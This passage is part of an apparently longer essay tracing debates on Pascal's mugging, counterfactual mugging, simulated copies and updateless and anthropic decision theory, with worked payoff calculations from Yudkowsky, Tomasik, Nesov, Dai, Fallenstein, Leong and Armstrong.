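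This convinces someone who already accepts that the future will be vast and wonders whether they are living at its start, but it does not help someone who wonders whether the future will be vast, because the room would look the same if humanity were about to die out. That person has to get the 226 bits from evidence about the future itself. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a similar objection to the penalty. Fixing global warming would affect all the people of later centuries, so we would have to start out thinking that humanity's chance of doing anything about it was one in hundreds of billions or worse. That seems far too pessimistic, and knowing what century it is does not solve the problem.

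The answer works better for truly gigantic numbers. In a world of a googolplex people, many more will hallucinate a torn sky than see a real one. Suppose the world contains *N* people and one in a billion has a false experience of this kind. Then *N*/10⁹ people have the false experience, and one person has the real one. Someone who has the experience and is sure that the world contains *N* people has about a 10⁹/*N* chance of being right. So thirders also have a reason to think that *N* cancels.

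But what remains after the cancellation may be large. In this example, paying saves an expected billion lives. Yudkowsky reached the same figure by letting billion-to-one evidence raise the probability from 1/*N* to 10⁹/*N*. His reasoner pays once the sky opens, and would have paid for any other huge *N*. A halfer must also multiply the expected billion by her credence that so large a world exists, while a thirder will be nearly certain that it does, because it contains so many people with her experience.

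Yudkowsky found it odd to hand over the money while being almost certain that it would do no good, and said he would question his prior instead. If you give something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then see evidence of ten billion to one in its favour, you should not calmly settle on 10⁻⁹⁰, because it is more likely that you chose the first number wrongly. He admitted that this departs from strict Bayesian updating, but thought it reasonable for a mind that cannot work out all the consequences of its assumptions. Someone who reasons this way would also give nothing to a mugger who merely asks them to *imagine* a torn sky.

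The penalty cannot replace the usual preference for simple hypotheses. If an offer to save *N* lives always had a probability of exactly 1/*N*, each possible offer would have an expected value of one life, and the total over infinitely many possible offers would be infinite. A penalty steeper than 1/*N* would avoid this but cause a different problem, according to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger could split a demand for $20 into 2,000 demands for a penny, each with a proportionally smaller reward. Someone with a steeper penalty might accept every small deal but refuse the large one, even though the totals are the same.

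Readers also looked for worlds in which great influence is common. One described a being who runs a googolplex simulations in a row. In every simulation, he offers a few people the chance to pay five dollars to keep one dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If one person in a billion gets such an offer, the offers are not rare enough to offset the stakes. But if at least one person refuses in each simulation, the last simulations receive nearly a googolplex of specks each, and ten billion people do not live for enough seconds to receive them all. Adding people solves this only if the offers become rarer, and then the discount applies again.

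The *Notes* point out that an infinite population is a more serious problem. If people are numbered from 0, person 0 could decide the fates of people 1 to 1,000, person 1 those of people 1,001 to 2,000, and so on forever. Everyone would then control a thousand lives, and nobody's life would have more than one controller. This is impossible in a finite population, so Hanson's argument for the discount works only if the number of people is finite or there is an agreed way to average over infinitely many.

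### Simulated people at the start of a large future

Yudkowsky thought the penalty had little to do with the simulation argument, but Tomasik thought the two have much the same effect. A future with enough computing power to make our choices matter enormously also has enough to simulate many people who only seem to live at its start. Tomasik used this point to test the view that helping people now is negligible compared with influencing the far future.

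Tomasik's unit is the amount of experience in a typical human year. *E* is the experience on Earth over the next century or two, and *N* now stands for the experience that an average civilization's computers will produce after the civilization spreads into space. The other quantities are ratios, which he roughly estimated.

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *E*/*N* | Near-term experience on Earth compared with that of the far future | 10⁻³⁰ or less |
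| *T* | Importance of a unit of future experience compared with one today | 10⁴ |
| *D* | Effectiveness of trying to help the far future compared with helping now | 10⁻³ |
| *F* | Share of future experience in detailed simulations of planets about to spread into space | 10⁻⁶ |

For every *E* units of experience on a real planet at our stage, there are *N* × *F* units on simulated ones. The chance of being on a real planet is therefore *E*/(*E* + *N* × *F*). Tomasik assumed that most of these simulations end before any far future begins, so an act aimed at the far future succeeds only on a real planet, where it is worth *N* × *T* × *D*. An act aimed at the near term is worth *E* on either kind. Dividing the expected value of the far-future act by that of the near-term act gives

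*T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

With no simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio is 10/10⁻³⁰, or 10³¹. With *F* at 10⁻⁶, it is about 10⁷. Acting for the far future is still ten million times better, but the advantage has shrunk by a factor of 10²⁴. A larger future no longer raises the ratio much, because the ratio cannot exceed *T* × *D*/*F*, whatever the value of *N*.

Tomasik's estimates are guesses. For *D*, he supposed that we might be 75 percent sure of doing good in the near term but only 53 percent sure in the far future. Subtracting the chance of doing harm leaves 50 percent and 6 percent, roughly a tenfold difference. He divided by another hundred because later generations may undo what we do. For *T*, he supposed that one part in 10,000 of future experience is a hundred million times as intense as ours. For *F*, he supposed that one part in 10,000 goes to simulating ancestors, and that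 one percent of this covers the period just before expansion into space. If *F* were 10⁻² and *T* were 1, the ratio would be 0.1, and helping now would be better. The model therefore shows how simulations limit the importance of the far future, but we cannot use it to work out where that limit is.

These figures put the chance of being on a real planet at only 10⁻²⁴, which few people would accept. Tomasik replied that the argument needs only a modest chance that such simulations exist. Whether that is true depends on how you count copies. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that *F* is zero and think there is a 1 percent chance that it is 10⁻⁶, which would mean 10²⁴ simulated Earths for each real one. A halfer remains about 99 percent sure of being real, so the ratio stays close to 10³¹, its value if nobody ran simulations.

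Tomasik instead adds up what all your decision copies do. On average there are 10²² simulated copies for each real one, and all of them do the same near-term good, so the ratio falls to 10³¹/10²², or 10⁹. A thirder who thinks of herself as a single person gets the same figure, because her chance of being real is one in 10²². But a halfer has to accept that she is choosing for all her copies, and a causal theorist will object that her act doesn't affect what they do.

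The model also assumes that the copies care about the people around them, and that helping a simulated person counts as much as helping a real one. If only real people count, both acts matter only on a real planet and the ratio returns to 10³¹. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that simulated people are conscious should value helping them a tenth as much, which raises the ratio only from 10⁷ to 10⁸.

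Discounting duplicates has a much larger effect. The people your copies help on 10²⁴ simulated Earths are nearly the same people each time. If together they count as little more than one Earth's population, the ratio is again close to 10³¹. Tomasik rejects this discount, partly because of Bostrom's argument from an infinite universe. He adds that simulations by different civilizations would differ in small ways, such as whether a particular neuron fires, even though the people in them made the same choices. But these differences are no bigger than Kent's misplaced dot, so anyone who thinks that nearly identical lives add little will not be persuaded.

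### A rule about belief or about caring

Yudkowsky insisted that the leverage penalty concerns what we believe, and asked what kind of world would make it true. He tentatively answered that each universe has a fixed amount of "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name for something he did not understand. Simpler universes get more of it, and each universe divides its share among its parts, so each part of a universe with *N* parts is only 1/*N* as real as the whole. It is hard to tell whether this makes you less *likely* to be a given person or makes that person *matter* less.

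Dai had proposed in the 2007 discussion that the same weight should serve as both an observer's probability and their moral weight. Dai argued that people who did not know who they were going to be would all want a person's moral weight to match the chance of being that person. Bostrom objected that in a simple universe with two similar observers, each has a probability of 1/2 but a moral weight of 1. Dai replied that the proposal requires the self-indication assumption, and also warned against applying the weight twice. Suppose there are two universes with one observer each, the second observer has twice the weight of the first, and you win a prize for guessing correctly which one you are. If you give the second a probability of 2/3 and also count its prize as twice as important, guessing "second" looks four times as good as guessing "first", when it should look only twice as good.

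The penalty could apply to the probability of controlling *N* lives or to the value of each life, and decisions about whether to save the *N* people can't show which. Someone who assigns a probability of 1/*N* to controlling *N* lives expects to save one life. Someone who is certain of controlling them but values each at 1/*N* of a life places the same total value on saving them. Distinguishing the two requires a choice in which the *N* people have nothing at stake.

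A bet on the dark-energy equations is such a choice. Suppose the physicist offers her colleague ten dollars if tomorrow's telescope readings contradict the equations. If he merely cares less about each member of a huge population, he has no reason to doubt the equations and will expect to lose. But if he believes in the penalty, he must expect the readings to contradict the equations and attribute all their earlier successes to luck. Few physicists would think that sensible, which is a strong reason not to treat the penalty as a general rule of belief.

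The discount also fails to cancel *N* when there are few observers. A mugger could threaten a single giant mind with as much suffering as *N* people could feel. Only two minds are then involved, so your chance of being the one with the five dollars is about 1/2, and *N* does not cancel. He could also threaten a vast number of pigs, which would bring no discount if you could not have been a pig. Counting each mind in proportion to how much its suffering matters would make *N* cancel, but then how likely you are to be a given mind would depend on your values. Yudkowsky suggested counting points in a causal network instead of people, but the number of such points need not match the amount of suffering either.

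So the penalty seems to combine a sound rule of belief with a limit on caring. If many people have the same evidence as the one with the power, as when Maria's copies sit in front of buttons that do nothing, each should doubt that the power is hers. But when the others can see that they are powerless, the penalty mainly stops enormous numbers from controlling one's decisions, and a limit on how much one cares would do that without casting doubt on physics. Such a limit has its own problem, which *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates with an immortal being who reaches the maximum after a million years and then has no reason to do anything.

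Dai suggested avoiding the choice between the two by asking what you would prefer everyone with your perceptions and memories to do, rather than which universe you are probably in. Maria would then ask whether she wants the note left on the table both last night and this morning. To answer, she needs to know how much she cares about the $100 and the $50,000, but not how likely she is to be the copy.

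## 2009 to 2014: Caring about a world that did not happen

Both situations Maria has to consider are real, since somebody sat in that room last night and somebody sits there this morning. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a harder choice, in which one of the two situations never happens.

### Paying for a lost prize

A predictor that never lies tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet it again, and your answer will have no other effect.

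Before the toss, someone who would pay had an equal chance of gaining $10,000 and losing $100, which is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Someone who would refuse the offer neither gains nor loses anything. If you had known about the offer in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing. But the predictor gives no warning, so you learn of the offer only after the coin has landed.

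On the many-worlds interpretation, you might pay for the sake of people in branches where the coin fell heads. Nesov ruled out this reason by supposing that the coin is deterministic and falls tails in nearly all branches, so hardly anyone would receive the $10,000.

The argument for refusing is that you know the coin fell tails, so paying costs $100 and brings nothing. CDT and EDT both imply that you should refuse, although they differ on Newcomb's problem. Paying has no good effects, and it isn't good news either, because you already know that you won't get the prize. One reader of the post argued that a commitment makes sense only while the result is unknown, and that someone who has seen the coin but still acts as if they hadn't is ignoring information.

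Another reader asked which information you should judge by. When you know only that someone will toss a coin, you want to be committed to paying, but once you know it fell tails, you wish you hadn't made the commitment. Judging by what you know after the toss seems natural because that is the situation you are in, but people who pay think it is the wrong way to choose a policy.

Some of their arguments are weak. One is that if the coin had fallen heads and the predictor had sent you away with nothing, you would have wished you were the sort of person who pays. But you would wish the same if the amounts were swapped, so that the predictor asked for $10,000 on tails and gave $100 on heads, even though paying would then lose $4,950 on average. So the wish alone can't show that you should pay, and you also have to work out the average gain or loss.

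A more everyday version has the same problem. While you are out, your neighbour pays $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and the ticket loses. Some readers thought you should repay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you may want to keep his friendship, and he would probably have given you the winnings whether or not you were the kind of person who repays a loss. You have no friendship with the predictor to protect, and its prize depends on whether you are that kind of person.

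### Perhaps the coin fell heads

Several readers defended paying in a way that needs no concern for unreal people. If the coin falls heads, the predictor must find out what you would have done on tails. Suppose it does so by running a simulated copy of you and telling the copy that the coin fell tails. Then one person is told "tails" in each case, the copy on heads and the original on tails. Halfing and thirding both give even odds that you are the copy. With a care weight of 1, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, which is $4,950 again. As in Newcomb's problem, even a causal theorist has a reason to pay, as long as the care weight is above 1/100.

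One reader tried to calculate the probability of being the simulation, got an answer of 2, and suspected a mistake. The correct probability depends on when the predictor runs the copy. If it always runs the copy before tossing the coin, a copy also exists when the coin lands tails, and that copy's payment changes nothing.

| | Copy, heads | Copy, tails | Original, tails | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
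| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $3,300 |
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $4,975 |

Both rules favour paying here, but halfing can lead a causal theorist to choose badly when the prize is different. If the prize were only $60, a policy of paying would lose $20 on average. A halfer would still pay, expecting to gain $5 (½ × $60 − ¼ × $100), while a thirder would expect to lose about $13 and refuse.

### A friend's copy and a losing bet

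In a related discussion, a critic tested this defence with two cases. In the first, the predictor doesn't simulate anybody, but if the coin falls heads, your penniless friend Bill runs a copy of you and lets it hear the predictor's request, just as if the coin had fallen tails. You again have an even chance of being a copy, so the critic thought the defence implied that you should pay. That would be absurd, because Bill's simulation doesn't affect the predictor or the prize.

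The defender replied that it did not imply this. The original loses $100 by paying, and Bill's copy achieves nothing by paying, so the expected result is a loss of $50. This is correct for a causal theorist, because the chance of being a copy gives them a reason to pay only if the copy's choice changes something.

The critic answered that it still matters whether Bill runs a copy of you. If you are the copy, the coin fell heads, and an accurate predictor has rewarded the original if you are the kind of person who pays. Your paying is then strong evidence that the original was rewarded, so under EDT you should pay when Bill runs a copy and refuse when he doesn't. The table assumes that a copy cares about the original as much as about itself.

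| | Nobody runs a copy | Only Bill runs a copy on heads | The predictor runs a copy on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| EDT | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Best policy beforehand | Pay | Pay | Pay |

The policy of paying is worth $4,950 in every column, because the real person's chances of winning and losing money are the same. Only someone who follows the best policy can ignore how the predictor works and what Bill does in his spare time. The defender accepted that the predictor's method matters, and admitted that without knowing how the predictor in Newcomb's problem works, even the case for taking one box there was not quite convincing.

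In the critic's other case, the predictor asks for $101 on tails and gives only $100 on heads. If the coin falls heads, it runs two copies of you. Three people might then hear that the coin fell tails, and two of them are copies. If you give each the same probability, paying seems to be worth

2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

But a policy of paying loses an average of 50 cents per round (½ × $100 − ½ × $101), or about $50 over a hundred rounds.

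The mistake is to give each copy credit for the whole prize. As the defender pointed out, the two copies can't each have the power to bring about the same $100. One therefore has to weight each copy by what its own choice changes, which depends on how the predictor combines the two answers. Suppose it gives the original $50 for each copy that pays. The sum is then

2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33

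and you should refuse. The result is two-thirds of the policy's loss, and the proportion stays the same whatever the amounts, so a thirder who makes this correction always agrees with the best policy in this case. Cooper and colleagues later proved a more general result of this kind.

Halfing gives the right answer in the critic's case even without the correction, because it puts the chance of being a copy at only ½. But with the correction, a halfer who follows CDT refuses too often. If the prize were $150, a policy of paying would gain $24.50 on average, yet the halfer would compare ½ × $75 with ½ × $101 and refuse. The halfer can avoid this only by treating the copies' choices as a single choice, which a causal theorist will not do.

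Now suppose the predictor gives the $100 only if *both* copies pay. Your choice as a copy matters only if the other copy pays. If you expect it to pay, your payment is worth $33 by the critic's calculation. If you expect it to refuse, your payment achieves nothing on heads and has an expected cost of about $34 on tails. Since the other copy reasons as you do, you expect it to do whatever you are inclined to do. Both policies are therefore ratifiable, meaning that someone who expects to follow either one has no reason to depart from it. But paying still loses 50 cents a round, so weighting the copies correctly does not ensure that a causal theorist ends up with the best policy.

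Under the opposite rule, one copy's payment is enough, so you should refuse if you expect the other copy to pay, and pay if you expect it to refuse. The only stable policy is to pay with a probability of 49.5 percent. If the copies can randomize independently, this is also the best policy, with an average gain of about $12 a round. It beats always paying or always refusing because there are two chances that somebody pays on heads and only one on tails.

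### When nobody runs a copy

A predictor may not need a simulation. One reader remarked that anybody who had read Yudkowsky's comments on the forum could be fairly sure that he would pay. If the predictor relies on that kind of evidence, then when the coin lands heads, nobody is told that it landed tails. So the person it asks for $100 is the original and can know it. Any remaining reason to pay would have to involve a hypothetical copy, the person who would have received the $10,000.

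*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure but no mysterious predictor. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice thinks, then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every game. By this reasoning, Alice should hide a low card, giving up 25 cents to save herself 75 cents in the case where she drew a high one. Most card players would hide it because they expect to play again. The puzzle is whether Alice should still hide it in the last game she will ever play.

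Academic philosophers were considering similar rules. Some had argued that if people do badly only because they cannot bind themselves in advance, the theory they follow is not at fault. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replied that this amounts to saying they would do better in some other situation. He described a "cohesive" decision theory, under which people act as they would have bound themselves to act, judging by their initial credences. They still use what they have learned, because a plan can include different actions for different circumstances, but new evidence doesn't change which plan is best.

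Several people asked Meacham why anyone should act on initial credences instead of current ones. He answered that they would be assuming their conclusion if they took the reasonable act to be the one standard theory recommends. He thought a rule should be judged by whether its recommendations seem right. That is a fair test, but it won't settle Nesov's puzzle, because people disagree about whether paying seems right.

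It is also unclear how far back "initial" goes. Meacham thought it arbitrary to use the first credences a person happened to have, and preferred the ones she ought to have had with no evidence at all. But with no evidence, she would not know what sort of predictor to expect. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If *q* is the chance of meeting this one instead of the first, being someone who pays is the better policy only if

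(1 − *q*) × $4,950 > *q* × $10,000

which means that *q* must be below about 33 percent. Meeting the first predictor would normally settle the matter, but a person who judges by initial credences can't dismiss the second one for that reason. She has to decide how likely each kind was before either appeared, and it is hard to see what she could base this on.

### Whether the other world matters

Once you know that the coin fell tails and that nobody ran a copy, whether you should pay depends on how much you care about what would have happened on heads. Let *h* be the value you put on a dollar in the heads world, as a fraction of the value you put on a dollar in the real one. Paying is better if *h* × $10,000 is more than $100, which means *h* is above 1/100.

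Nesov later argued that *h* is a matter of preference. People can care about a world that nobody simulates, even more than they care about the real one. Another reader illustrated this by changing the prize to a month's holiday anywhere you like. The predictor doesn't have to simulate the holiday or even work out where you would have gone. You might still care enough about that other version of you getting the holiday to pay the $100.

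Dai's essay *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) connected this view to the meaning of probability. Probabilities might represent beliefs about which possible world is real. If all possible worlds are real, they might instead represent beliefs about which one you are in, how real each one is, or how much you care about each. Dai leaned towards the last reading, because any choice of initial weights seems arbitrary, and people are allowed to have arbitrary values. On this reading, giving heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss means caring equally about the heads world and the tails world, and seeing the coin fall tails need not change that.

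A reader objected that if the weights are up to us, we might as well care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai replied that most people care about the other worlds too and want to make them better. But by the same reasoning, someone who cares only about the real world makes no mistake by refusing to pay, so on Dai's reading paying is reasonable but not required.

It also allows for intermediate positions, which Dai raised in a later discussion. If the price is $100 and the prize is $101, a person who cares equally about both worlds will pay, but paying requires an *h* above 99 percent. With a chance at $10,000, someone might pay and still care far more about the real world. Selfish concern is especially hard to fit in. In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), Dai was still undecided about whether people should freeze their selfish values as they are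 now or rewind them to an earlier point of view.

A variant of the puzzle replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even and gives the prize if it is odd. Before being asked, you don't know the digit, so you would give each outcome a 50% chance, and the expected value of being someone who pays is the same as with the coin. But if the digit is even, the world where you win is mathematically impossible, whereas in the coin version it merely didn't happen. Nesov was willing to let people care about impossible worlds too. Many people who would pay in the coin version may hesitate here, although those who pay only because of the expected value have no obvious reason to hesitate.

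People who refuse to pay can also state a consistent view. Chris Leong, a LessWrong contributor, described a person who cares about other versions of herself only if, for all she knows, she might be one of them. She might pay a predictor that runs a copy of her, but would refuse one that doesn't. Some people would pay in either case, and Leong challenged them to explain what was wrong with this person's values.

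### Minds that nobody runs

Benja Fallenstein, another contributor to the forum, had offered one answer in 2014. Fallenstein coined the word "l-zombie", short for "logical zombie", for a person who could have existed but doesn't. Running the right program would produce that person's thoughts, including "I am conscious, so I must exist", but nobody ever runs it, so nobody has those thoughts.

This makes it harder to explain how you know that you are not an l-zombie. An l-zombie would reason just as you do, and unless the universe is enormous, most possible people are never born. Fallenstein's solution was to consider what happens if everyone infers their own existence from their own consciousness. The l-zombies get it wrong, but no one ever experiences their mistake, so everyone who actually has this thought is correct. It is therefore a good rule to follow, as long as the l-zombies' mistakes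 do no harm.

In a counterfactual mugging, l-zombies can do harm. Fallenstein imagined a coin with only one chance in a thousand of landing heads. It has landed heads, and a predictor asks you whether to give humanity a good future or destroy it. If it had landed tails, the predictor would have done the *opposite* of what it predicted you would choose on heads. Before the toss, humanity's chance of survival was therefore 0.1 percent if you are someone who chooses the good future, and 99.9 percent if you are someone who chooses destruction. On tails, the version of you who hears that the coin landed heads is an l-zombie, and its choice decides what happens to everyone. Fallenstein concluded that you should choose destruction but be deeply sad about it, because if anybody is really there to make the choice, humanity is doomed.

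In 2010, Fallenstein thought the only reason to choose this way was that you would have wanted to commit to it in advance. That reason doesn't apply if the predictor tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple on the other result. Everyone has always been able to see that the star isn't purple, so nobody has ever had a reason to commit. By 2014, Fallenstein thought you should choose the same way even in this case, because if the star had turned purple, the people who see an ordinary star would be l-zombies, and their choices would still matter.

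Some readers thought the idea of an l-zombie was confused. If you work out everything a program would do, they argued, you have run it, and if nobody runs it, it doesn't think or decide anything. A calculator that nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9. Others replied that a program has a definite output whether or not anybody runs it, just as pi has a definite googolth digit, and that you can often predict the output without going through every step.

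The reply is enough for Fallenstein's purpose, because the predictor only has to know what you would choose. But the argument still assumes that you should care about the world where the l-zombie's choice matters. Fallenstein wrote that your mind, considered as a mathematical process, has no evidence about how the coin landed, because it is the same in both worlds. A conscious person does have such evidence. One reader added that if each version cares only about worlds where it exists, the versions want different things and could bargain as two people would.

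Fallenstein had another objection to letting one's existence count as evidence. Suppose a predictor wakes you in 2100 and gives you a button that will cause you terrible pain if you press it. Humanity has either flourished or died out, and you think these are equally likely. The predictor gives you the button only if humanity flourished and it predicted that you would press it, or if humanity died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. If you work out what the world is probably like given each choice, you will find that humanity probably flourished if you press the button and died out if you don't, so you may press it. But pressing saves nobody, because humanity's fate was already settled. Fallenstein showed that the result is the same if you keep the original odds but care only about worlds where you are really there, holding the button.

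A reader asked whether this was just the case of the smoker with the bad gene. It is, in the respect that matters. A causal theorist won't press the button, because pressing it only causes pain. So the case is a problem for people who refuse to pay Nesov's predictor on EDT grounds, but not for those who refuse on CDT grounds.

### A coin that costs money either way

About ten years after Nesov's post, Leong and the contributor Cousin_it independently thought of a symmetrical version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The predictor tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 whichever way it fell. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid on the *other* result.

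| What you would do | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |

Once you know how the coin fell, refusing saves you $100 whatever you would have done on the other result. But if you therefore refuse on both results, you end up $9,900 worse off than someone who pays on both, and this time the loss is in the real world. Leong took this as evidence against considering only the possibilities that fit what you know.

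A critic replied that you can pay here without caring about any unreal person. You would presumably reason the same way on either result, so paying on heads is strong evidence that you would have paid on tails, and therefore that you are about to receive $10,000. That is an ordinary reason for a follower of EDT to pay, as in Newcomb's problem. It gives no reason to pay in Nesov's original case, where the only person who could benefit is the one who would have seen heads. Leong agreed that paying in the new case does not commit anyone to paying in the old one. He suggested weakening the link between the choices on heads and tails by asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, so that paying one amount would not automatically mean paying the other. But the choices would still be closely linked, because someone who refuses on principle will refuse both.

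Cousin_it also tried to turn Nesov's own puzzle into a sure gain. Suppose people can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. Someone willing to pay the predictor can bet $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she gets $10,000 from the predictor and loses the bet. If it lands tails, she wins the bet and pays the predictor $100. Either way she ends up $4,950 ahead of someone who refuses to pay and doesn't bet. Leong objected that anybody who could place such a bet would know about the offer in advance and could commit to paying. Someone who refuses after the toss can agree that committing beforehand would have been wise.

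In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong later lowered the payment the predictor asks for to one dollar and raised the potential loss to a million dollars. The predictor does that much damage to you if it predicted that you would have refused to pay on the other result. Leong was responding to a complaint by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that arguments for maximizing expected utility make the doubtful assumption that once people make an observation, they stop caring about worlds where it went differently.

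One reader still refused to pay, because the version of him who saw the other result did not exist, so nothing could happen to it. Another pointed out that the first reader had just told everyone what he would have done on that result, so the predictor would know it too, and the damage would happen to him. The first reader then wondered whether he had misunderstood the problem. He could have paid the dollar without giving up his view, since the damage is in the real world and refusing is a sign that it will happen. A strict causal theorist has to keep the dollar and expect the damage, because paying would not prevent it.

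## 2011 to 2017: Replacing the question of who one is with what one cares about

Someone who pays Nesov's predictor follows a policy regardless of how the coin fell. A person who may be a copy can likewise ignore which one she is and choose for everyone she might be. This idea is older than Nesov's post.

### Choosing for everyone one might be

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, imagined an oracle, an unconscious machine built to improve social welfare by answering questions. For each question, the oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is about to answer. It calculates what would happen if all of them gave the same answer, does this for each possible answer, and picks the one with the best results, without having to work out which instance it is.

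Dai thought people could choose this way too. If you are betting on a coin that someone has already tossed, there are worlds where it landed heads and worlds where it landed tails, and both contain people who can't tell themselves apart from you. You can ask what would happen if all of them took the bet, instead of asking how likely the coin is to have landed heads.

The physicist Jacques Mallah replied that you still need to know the relative weights of the heads and tails worlds, and that these weights serve as probabilities. He was right, and Dai's later theory allows for such weights. But they apply to whole worlds, so you don't also need a probability of being one person rather than another in the same world.

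Mallah also worried that the oracle's detailed simulations would be full of conscious people, created just to answer questions as trivial as whether to buy one can of vegetables or two. Dai answered that the oracle's builders could tell it to ignore those people, and that nobody could prove this choice wrong on purely objective grounds. People may value thoughts in a simulated world differently from thoughts at their own level, and Dai guessed that evolution would not favour creatures who valued both equally. On this view, a copy makes no mistake whether it cares about nothing outside its simulation or only about the original.

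In 2002, Dai compared being "all of them" with being one of them, using a version of the Presumptuous Philosopher. You think it equally likely that the universe is small, with one version of you in it, or large, with a trillion identical versions. You can find out by running an experiment that costs every version of you $1. If you skip it and wrongly assume that the universe is large, you suffer a heavy loss. Let *k* be how many times worse it is for a trillion versions to lose a dollar each than for one version to lose a dollar, and let *L* be how many times worse the heavy loss is than losing a dollar.

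If you think of yourself as all your versions, the experiment costs ½ × 1 + ½ × *k* and skipping it costs ½ × *L*, so you are indifferent when *L* is 1 + *k*. If you think of yourself as one version, the experiment costs 1 and skipping it costs *q* × *L*, where *q* is the probability that you are in the small universe. The two ways of thinking give the same verdict only if

*q* = 1/(1 + *k*)

If a trillion losses are a trillion times as bad as one, *q* is about one in a trillion, as a thirder would say. If they are no worse than one, *q* is 1/2. Dai thought that *k* could reasonably be anything in between, depending on how you value identical copies, so no principle of reasoning could settle *q*. Dai also saw that you could avoid this conclusion by fixing *q* in advance and letting the loss of a dollar matter more in one universe than in the other. As with the leverage penalty, no one can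 tell from your choices whether you have adjusted a probability or a value.

### How this became updateless choice

Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) describes a case where the probability of being the original does not affect your choice. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you press C.

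To reach this answer, you have to compare the results for both people together, because how good it is to get vaccine A depends on what the other person gets. One reader drew the general lesson that a person should choose a whole strategy, and that not knowing where she is limits which strategies she can choose, because people who can't tell their situations apart must do the same thing.

Two months later, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described what became known as updateless decision theory. Suppose you are a program, *S*, whose input is everything you remember and perceive. *S* gives the same output wherever it is run on that input, so you consider every such run in all the worlds you care about and choose the output with the best results overall. You never set a world's probability to zero because of what you have observed. A world where nothing depends on your output for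 this input adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect your choice.

This still allows learning. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, you state a probability that the next ball will be red, and you get a score for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so after one red ball you should say 4/9. Ordinary updating gives the same answer. The two methods give different answers when your output matters in a world that your observations rule out, as it does when Nesov's predictor forecasts your answer.

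The 2009 version chose an output for each input separately, a flaw that Dai corrected the next year. Suppose two copies see the numbers 1 and 2 on their doors and win a prize only if they press different buttons. Neither has a reason to prefer one button until it knows what the other will do. In the corrected version, the program first scores every complete plan, with an action for each possible observation. It then reads the number on its door and takes the action that the best plan gives for that number. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out this version formally. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai gave up the earlier method of weighting observer-moments in favour of this theory.

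### The price of a ticket

Armstrong (2011, revised until 2017) applied the same approach to Bostrom's Incubator in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. In his version, the machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two identical people if it lands tails, and offers everyone it creates a ticket that pays £1 on tails. What is the most a person should pay for the ticket?

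The usual method is to work out the expected gain from the probability of tails, but the answer also depends on whether a buyer who cares about the other person counts that person's ticket as well as her own. A follower of CDT counts only her own ticket because she has no effect on what the other person does, while a follower of EDT counts both because if she buys a ticket, the other person almost certainly does too.

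| | Counts only her own ticket | Counts both tickets on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 50p | 67p |
| Thirding | 67p | 80p |

Someone who pays 67p could be either a thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT. The 80p price comes from counting the second person twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the winnings. If everybody pays 80p, together they lose an average of 20p per toss.

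Armstrong concluded that probability is the wrong tool here because the usual ways of giving it a meaning fail. If it means long-run frequency, or being right as often as one expects to be, it is unclear whether to count tosses or people, as with Beauty's wakings. Intuition helps little because our ancestors never had to deal with being copied. Arguments that bad credences lead to sure losses depend on an assumption about how much each copy cares about the others' losses.

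His anthropic decision theory therefore uses only facts that halfers and thirders agree on, namely the odds of the coin, the payoffs, what the people want, and the fact that identical people choose alike. It also assumes that people can commit to later choices, provided that their later selves remember the commitment and want the same things. This is enough for Sleeping Beauty, who can make a plan on Sunday. Nobody exists before the Incubator runs, so Armstrong added the principle that it should make no difference how a situation came about. The people the Incubator creates can then act as if they were copies of someone who had made a plan for them.

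Let *x* be the price. If the planner adds up everyone's gains, a policy of buying is worth

½ × 2 × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*

which is positive below 67p. If the planner averages the gains, it is worth ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, which is positive only below 50p. The first planner bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, though both agree that the coin was fair.

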